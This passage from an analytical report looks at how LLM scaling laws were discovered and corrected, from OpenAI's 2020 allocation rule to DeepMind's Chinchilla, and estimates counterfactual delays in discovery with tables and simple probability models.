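The two groups' compute laws were also closer than their exponents made them look. Without correcting for batch size, Kaplan and colleagues reported that loss falls as *C*^(−0.057), while DeepMind's results imply an exponent between −0.155 and −0.178. DeepMind's exponents describe only the loss above an irreducible floor, which OpenAI's formula does not have. When Pearce and Song fitted OpenAI's formula to losses simulated with DeepMind's, again leaving out embeddings, they got exponents of −0.066 to −0.069.

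### Why the correction took 26 months

OpenAI published its allocation rule in January 2020, and DeepMind corrected it in March 2022. The gap may mean that independent checking was slow, or that others stopped looking because OpenAI's paper seemed to have settled the question. Hoffmann and colleagues favor the second explanation, at least for the choice of model size. They write that many laboratories followed OpenAI's paper and GPT-3's training setup, training ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens.

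| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM, 2019 | 8.3 billion | 157 billion | 19 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1, 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher, 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG, 2022 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

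NVIDIA's 2019 model had almost exactly the ratio of tokens to parameters that DeepMind would choose for Chinchilla, although it was trained on the same text more than four times over. After OpenAI's paper, the ratio fell to less than a tenth of that. The paper's advice about allocation may have misled the field, but the fall shown in the table could also have come from keeping the number of tokens fixed as models grew. NVIDIA trained all three of its GPT-2-type models on the same 157 billion tokens, so its smallest had 443 tokens per parameter and its largest 19. A laboratory that used the same number of tokens for a model as large as GPT-3 would have ended up with 0.9, even if it had never read OpenAI's advice.

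Once most large models had trained on about the same amount of text, comparing them could show only the benefit of size. A formula fitted to training runs that vary too little predicts other runs poorly. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports tests of formulas fitted to runs that all used the same ratio of tokens to parameters. At other ratios, OpenAI's joint formula had an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.50, and DeepMind's had 0.78.

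The compute needed to check OpenAI's exponent does not explain the delay. The largest runs in Porian and colleagues' study took about 0.3 petaflop-days each, a small amount for the laboratories that were building these models. Porian and colleagues knew what answer to expect and had better training recipes, so a team in 2020 would have found the check harder. But the constants MIT published in 2019 implied exponents of about 0.55 for its largest datasets, and nobody seems to have compared them with OpenAI's 0.73. People could have found grounds for doubt without training any models, which favors the view that they had stopped looking.

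Shortly before the Chinchilla paper, a DeepMind team that included several of the same researchers studied the scaling of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. They used a fixed number of training tokens, as OpenAI had, which hid the problem with the rule that the Chinchilla paper later corrected. Hoffmann and colleagues note that the earlier study may therefore have underestimated the benefits of the mixture-of-experts design.

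OpenAI's paper probably did delay the correction, because it gave other laboratories a precise answer to use. But they also got the question of how to divide a fixed compute budget from it. Hoffmann and colleagues present their work as revisiting that question, and they take the assumption of a power law and the estimate of six operations per parameter per token from OpenAI. The 26 months are therefore the time it took to correct a published rule. A group starting without OpenAI's paper would have had no wrong answer to overcome, but it would have had to think of the question itself.

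## How long the delay would have been

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long another group would have taken to find the scaling laws without OpenAI's paper. The closest published estimates are of how much sooner other laboratories trained very large models because of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020.

The delay also depends on what OpenAI would have done instead. It might have kept the scaling study private but still published GPT-3, kept both private, or never done the study at all.

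### What readers could have learned from GPT-3

If OpenAI had published only GPT-3, a careful reader could have recovered most of the scaling laws from it. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. They printed the depth, width, batch size and learning rate of every one. They also plotted loss against compute over the course of training for these eight models and six tiny ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters. The lowest points on the curves follow a power law, which Gwern gives in his 2020 essay "The Scaling Hypothesis" as

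$$L = 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

with *C* in petaflop-days. This is the compute law, with nearly the same exponent as OpenAI's 0.050, and it extends the earlier trend by two orders of magnitude. In this case the delay for the compute law is four months.

The other laws would have taken some work. Compute is about six times the model's size times the number of tokens, so a reader could divide the compute at any point on a curve by six times the model's size to find how many tokens the model had seen. Doing this for every curve would produce the grid of losses by model size and data needed to fit a joint formula. To get an allocation rule, the reader could pick several amounts of compute and note which model has the lowest loss at each.

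That rule would probably have been wrong in the same way as OpenAI's. Brown and colleagues left embeddings out of both the parameter counts and the compute in this plot, and the distortion is greatest for tiny models like the six they added. But a rule with the wrong exponent would still count as an equivalent discovery by the test used here.

Readers would not have learned anything from the plot about the effect of a model's proportions, because no two of the eight models are the same size but have different proportions. Brown and colleagues cite the scaling paper for the claim that proportions matter little.

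Readers would also have missed Kaplan and colleagues' warning that they expected their laws to break down at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, when GPT-3 had already used 3,640. Gwern had read their paper, yet he extended the line to a thousand times GPT-3's compute and got a loss of 1.24, well below the 1.7 nats they had suggested as a possible floor. He also wrote that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss, but he was comparing bits with nats. In nats, the loss fell by a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. Even an enthusiast with both papers could misread the curves, so turning the GPT-3 plot into a reliable set of laws might have taken months.

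A bigger problem with this case is that OpenAI would probably not have published the most important scaling law in the GPT-3 paper if it had wanted to keep the laws secret. A censored version might have contained only test scores, which are a much poorer guide to the benefits of scale. Before GPT-3 came out, some researchers had noticed that Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model beat NVIDIA's, which was half the size, by only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the LAMBADA record from 68% to 76%, and to 86% when given a few worked examples first.

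Scores from eight models would still have shown a trend. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3, quotes a participant who said the growth of abilities with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". This is weak evidence of what people learned from GPT-3 alone, since the participants could also have read the scaling paper.

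### If OpenAI had withheld both

OpenAI delayed publishing its GPT-3 paper. In *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022), part of a series for the research group Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier guesses that the model finished training in October 2019, seven months before the paper appeared. He quotes an OpenAI staff member who told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper, and that waiting was nerve-racking because another group might publish first.

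Keeping the results private for years would have been harder, because people change jobs. On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei was leaving with "a handful" of colleagues to start a new project. By February 2022, five of the ten authors of the scaling paper were at Anthropic, the company he co-founded, including Kaplan and McCandlish, who had led the study. Anyone who had done the experiments once could repeat them in a few months without taking any files from OpenAI.

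It is less clear whether they would have published. That month, they and other Anthropic researchers wrote about scaling laws in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022). They reprinted OpenAI's curves and credited earlier work with first noticing the smooth improvement and expressing it as a formula. They also argued that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models, while nobody can predict which specific abilities, including harmful ones, will appear. People who believe that have a reason to keep an unpublished scaling law to themselves. The departures would certainly have spread the knowledge to a second laboratory, but perhaps not to the public.

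Some knowledge had left OpenAI even earlier, when the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving moved to DeepMind in October 2019, before either paper was out. He told Cottier that DeepMind's team began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, partly for AI safety research, and that GPT-3 later "did add an organizational push". He did not say that he brought any formula with him. Cottier also suspects that researchers sometimes hear about unpublished work at other laboratories.

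A rumor could have shortened the search even if it contained no numbers. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important thing to reveal about the atomic bomb was that it could exist, because scientists work differently on a problem they know has an answer. The comparison suits GPT-3 better than the scaling laws, because researchers already knew from Baidu's work that loss follows power laws. They lacked a reason to ask about compute, and a rumor that OpenAI used such curves to plan its models would have given them one.

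### If OpenAI had never done the study

Without the study, OpenAI would probably still have built a successor to GPT-2, since its leaders had believed in larger models for years, but it might have designed the model differently. Brown and colleagues say the scaling analysis led them to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model took about as much compute as RoBERTa-Large, which has 355 million parameters. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, RoBERTa-Large must have processed about two trillion tokens, nearly seven times as many as GPT-3. A team that trained models in the usual way would have used GPT-3's compute to train a much smaller model.

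OpenAI had published results for four sizes of GPT-2. If it had also published results for several sizes of GPT-2's successor, other researchers would have had some of the data for a model-size law, and the delay could have been shorter than if OpenAI had done the study and hidden everything. However, Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of GPT-3 partly to test the power law from the study, so they might have trained fewer without the study.

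Kaplan could also have studied scaling elsewhere, but he would have needed access to a large language dataset and a computing cluster, which in 2019 meant finding another company to work with.

### Was somebody else about to find them?

One published view is that the discovery of scaling laws was close because Baidu and MIT had already published near-equivalents. In forum discussions of Gwern's essay, critics added that models were growing without OpenAI's help, that hardware was getting cheaper, and that any large company was bound to notice that bigger models did better.

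This argument is strong for the components that were already published and weaker for the compute law. Nobody is known to have done the few lines of algebra that lead from Baidu's or MIT's numbers to a compute law or an allocation rule. All the necessary parts were available by late 2019, and had been largely available for months, so having them was evidently not enough for someone to derive the law.

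Gwern's essay is the best-known statement of the opposite view, that other laboratories lacked the conviction to look. He thought Google Brain was too practical and short-term in its focus to gamble on an expensive language model. He thought DeepMind believed that general intelligence required finding the right algorithms and assembling something like a brain piece by piece, using scale to improve each piece. Both had the money, hardware and staff, but not "the courage of their convictions". OpenAI had less money, so it could not win by DeepMind's methods and had less to lose by betting on scale.

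Gwern himself gives some support for this in the essay. He had read the scaling papers, yet he thought the results of other large models showed the curves starting to bend, and that scaling beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. If someone so interested in scale had doubts, a research manager with other uses for the money would have had more.

Gwern's forecast was less accurate. On October 26, 2020, he noted that after 152 days no announced model had come near GPT-3 or even exceeded the 17 billion parameters of Microsoft's model. The next month, DeepMind began training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, but it published nothing about the model for another year, so outsiders could not have known. By May 2022, Gwern reported in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that several organizations had made their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritizing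 scaling.

That does not refute his argument about 2019, because DeepMind had seen GPT-3 by then. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* comes to a similar conclusion from case studies. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but they seemed to hold back because they didn't know how useful it would be or how predictably scaling would improve performance. Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, supports the claim about computing power, since by Cottier's figures it used about a third as much compute as GPT-3.

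But conviction mattered much more for building GPT-3 than for finding the formulas. Training the largest model in OpenAI's study, with 1.5 billion parameters, for 250,000 steps takes about 14 petaflop-days, less than half a percent of what GPT-3 needed. No manager had to risk the company's future on it. The MIT team found its formula with far less hardware and had no wish to build giant models.

Conviction could still have affected the allocation rule indirectly. A laboratory has little reason to ask how to divide money between model size and data unless it plans to spend millions of dollars on one training run. Once it does, the question is hard to avoid, because the engineers have to choose the number of parameters before they can start. This suggests that the rule would have come fairly soon after the next very large training project, and that anything that delayed such projects would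 have delayed the rule too.

### What near-simultaneous discoveries imply

Sociologists have long used coincidences of this kind to argue that discoveries are more or less inevitable. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus and the theory of natural selection. Robert Merton argued in 1961 that this is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries seem to have a single author only because rivals dropped their own work when they saw the result in print. Cottier applies the same idea to AI in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, where he writes that independent discovery by two groups helps one judge how much difference a single group's decision made.

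MIT's and OpenAI's joint formulas are a clear example of simultaneous discovery, and they justify a delay of zero for that component. They are weaker evidence about the other components, because lists of simultaneous discoveries leave out those that only one group made. Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries, and each is made at random by an average of one group over a decade. By the Poisson distribution, which describes such random counts, 368 of them are made by nobody, 368 by exactly one group, and 264 by two or more. Of the 632 discoveries that somebody made, 368 therefore depended on a single group and would not have been made that decade if that group had done something else. A historian who looked only at the 264 simultaneous discoveries would miss these, and could wrongly conclude that individual discoverers hardly matter.

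OpenAI's allocation rule looks like one of these single discoveries, but it could also be one of Merton's hidden coincidences. After January 2020, anyone with a half-formed plan to measure the best model size would have read OpenAI's answer and probably moved on. Abandoned plans leave no record, so it is impossible to tell from publications which it was.

The short gap between the MIT and OpenAI papers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose groups find a given formula at random times, at a constant average rate. A gap of four months is then reasonably compatible with an average gap anywhere from six weeks to six and a half years, if one rules out only the most surprising 5% at each end. People also discuss this gap partly because it was so short, which makes it less representative.

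### Four groups and an unknown rate

A simple calculation shows how much depends on a number that nobody knows. Suppose four groups could have published an equivalent result, and each has the same yearly chance *p* of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that none of them has published after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(4*t*). The median delay is the time at which this falls to one half:

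$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{4\ln(1-p)}$$

If *p* is 25%, the median delay is about 7 months. If it is 5%, the delay is about 3.4 years.

| Yearly chance per group | Median delay, independent groups | Median delay if all four act together | Chance of no result in two years, independent groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7 months | 2.4 years | 10% |
| 10% | 1.6 years | 6.6 years | 43% |
| 5% | 3.4 years | 13.5 years | 66% |

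One clue about which row applies to the allocation rule is that nobody outside OpenAI published such a rule in 2018 or 2019, after Baidu's study had appeared. If four groups each had a 5% chance a year of publishing one, the chance that none would do so in those two years is about two in three. With a 25% chance a year, it is only one in ten. If the two rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the lack of a published rule makes the lower one more than six times as likely as the higher.

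That would be an important result if the chances of finding scaling laws had stayed the same from year to year, but they almost certainly rose once GPT-2 made large language models more interesting. The years after January 2020 would be a better guide, except that everybody could then read OpenAI's answer, so those years can't show how soon others would have found it on their own.

The estimated delay depends heavily on how much weight the silence is given. If every group's yearly chance of finding scaling laws was equally likely to be 25% or 5%, the median delay is about 15 months. Adjusting those odds for the two silent years raises it to about 33 months. The true delay could be shorter than both estimates if interest in large models had pushed every group's chance above 25% by 2020.

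The groups' chances were not independent, either, because the groups read the same papers, hired from the same small pool of people and bought the same chips. An impressive model from any of them would have made all of them more interested in the question, and a disappointing one might have put them all off. The third column of the table gives the extreme case, in which either all four groups publish in a given year or none does. Discovery then comes no sooner with four groups than with one, and a yearly chance of 25% gives a median delay of 2.4 years. The reality lies somewhere between the two columns, so counting capable laboratories makes discovery seem more certain than it was.

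### A range for each component

The ranges below are this report's own judgement, not published estimates. Each is meant to have about an 80% chance of containing the true delay, measured from January 2020 to the publication of an equivalent result.

| Component | GPT-3 published, scaling paper withheld | Both withheld | Study never done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data law | None | None | None |
| Joint formula | None | None | None |
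| Model-size law | 0–4 months | 0–18 months | 0–18 months |
| Compute law with its allocation rule | 4–18 months | 9–36 months | 6–36 months |
| Weak dependence on architecture | 1–12 months | 1–12 months | 1–12 months |

The two zeros are the safest entries because Baidu and MIT had already published the form of both laws. Neither had tested large transformers, which is a fair reason to doubt their exponents and how far one could extrapolate from them.

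The delay for the model-size law depends on what counts as finding it. MIT's formula contains such a law, so the delay could be zero. A stricter standard would require a curve for bigger transformers, which GPT-3's plot would have provided in May 2020. Even without GPT-3, NVIDIA's results for three model sizes in March 2020 suggested the same pattern, and a fourth or fifth size from any large laboratory would have made it hard to miss.

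Because of the Berkeley paper, the claim about architecture could have been delayed by as little as one month. The Berkeley team measured learning speed, so the upper limit allows for readers who would want a direct comparison of final losses. That limit hardly changes between the three cases because GPT-3 adds no evidence about model shape.

The compute law and the allocation rule have the longest delays and the widest ranges. If OpenAI had published GPT-3 with its loss curves, the compute law would have appeared with it. Somebody would still have had to analyze the curves or run new experiments to find the allocation rule. DeepMind was already preparing Gopher and faced the same decision about model size. A delay of about eight months for the pair seems most likely. If OpenAI had left the curves out of the paper, the delay would have been closer to the upper limit of 18 months.

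If OpenAI had withheld both papers, a delay of about a year and a half seems most likely. The lower limit of nine months is roughly how long the Berkeley researchers might have needed to repeat their experiments at several budgets and fit a line to the best model sizes. The upper limit of three years gives fairly heavy weight to the lack of published work on the question in 2018 and 2019. It could be too low if laboratories had also lost interest in very large models, since they would then have had no reason to study the question.

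The central guess is about the same if OpenAI had never done the study, but the range starts earlier because OpenAI might still have published a series of large models for others to analyze.

### The delay in large training runs

Large training runs and scaling laws did not have to arrive together, and Cottier's estimates are about the runs.

He first asks when people would have expected a model that used as much compute as GPT-3, judging by what they knew just before it appeared. He combines three answers:

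| Basis for the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for a run ten times above it | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| A remark by one researcher at an AI safety laboratory | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The weighted average is 11 months, and Cottier gives a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. That interval excludes two of the three estimates it is based on. Cottier says it should probably be wider, because the first two estimates share the same data and trend. He also prefers the second estimate, which by itself would mean GPT-3 was barely early. The 11-month figure is best read as somewhere between a couple of months and two years.

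His second estimate is closer to the counterfactual. He guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell how much of the speedup came from inside information, from the paper, or from the excitement that followed. That excitement surged only when people began posting examples of what GPT-3 could do, after OpenAI had let some of them use it.

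Technical details seem to have mattered less than the demonstration. In *Publication decisions for large language models*, another part of the series, Cottier estimates that publishing GPT-3's training settings saved imitators about 8% of the compute they would otherwise have needed. He thinks this saved EleutherAI, a volunteer group, about two weeks in building its 20-billion-parameter model.

These estimates suggest that withholding the scaling paper alone would have delayed other laboratories' large models by perhaps a few months at most. GPT-3 would still have shown them what scale could do, and most observers had paid little attention to the scaling paper before GPT-3 appeared. The forum post *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* gives the paper a larger role, saying that OpenAI's clear account of scaling gave researchers a justification for investing more in compute. But the post treats the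 scaling and GPT-3 papers together, so it does not show that the scaling formulas would have had this effect without GPT-3.

If OpenAI had withheld both papers, a delay of 6 to 18 months for models of GPT-3's size seems reasonable, though this is again the report's own judgement. A much longer delay would require removing more than those two papers. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* is an essay that imagines a world without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, in which companies buy chips and refit data centers years later than they did. It describes a scenario and does not calculate a delay, and most of the lost time comes from the absence of those three companies.

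A delay in 2020 would not necessarily have delayed later models. If the main obstacle was a missing idea, every later model would have been late by a similar amount. If it was the cost of hardware, OpenAI had only spent the money earlier, and a laboratory that started a year later could have caught up by using cheaper chips. The evidence about DeepMind and Google suggests that the missing idea was the main obstacle for models of GPT-3's size, which both could already afford. Models a hundred times more expensive needed new data centers and new investors, so their timing would have depended less on the date of the first demonstration and more on the speed of construction.
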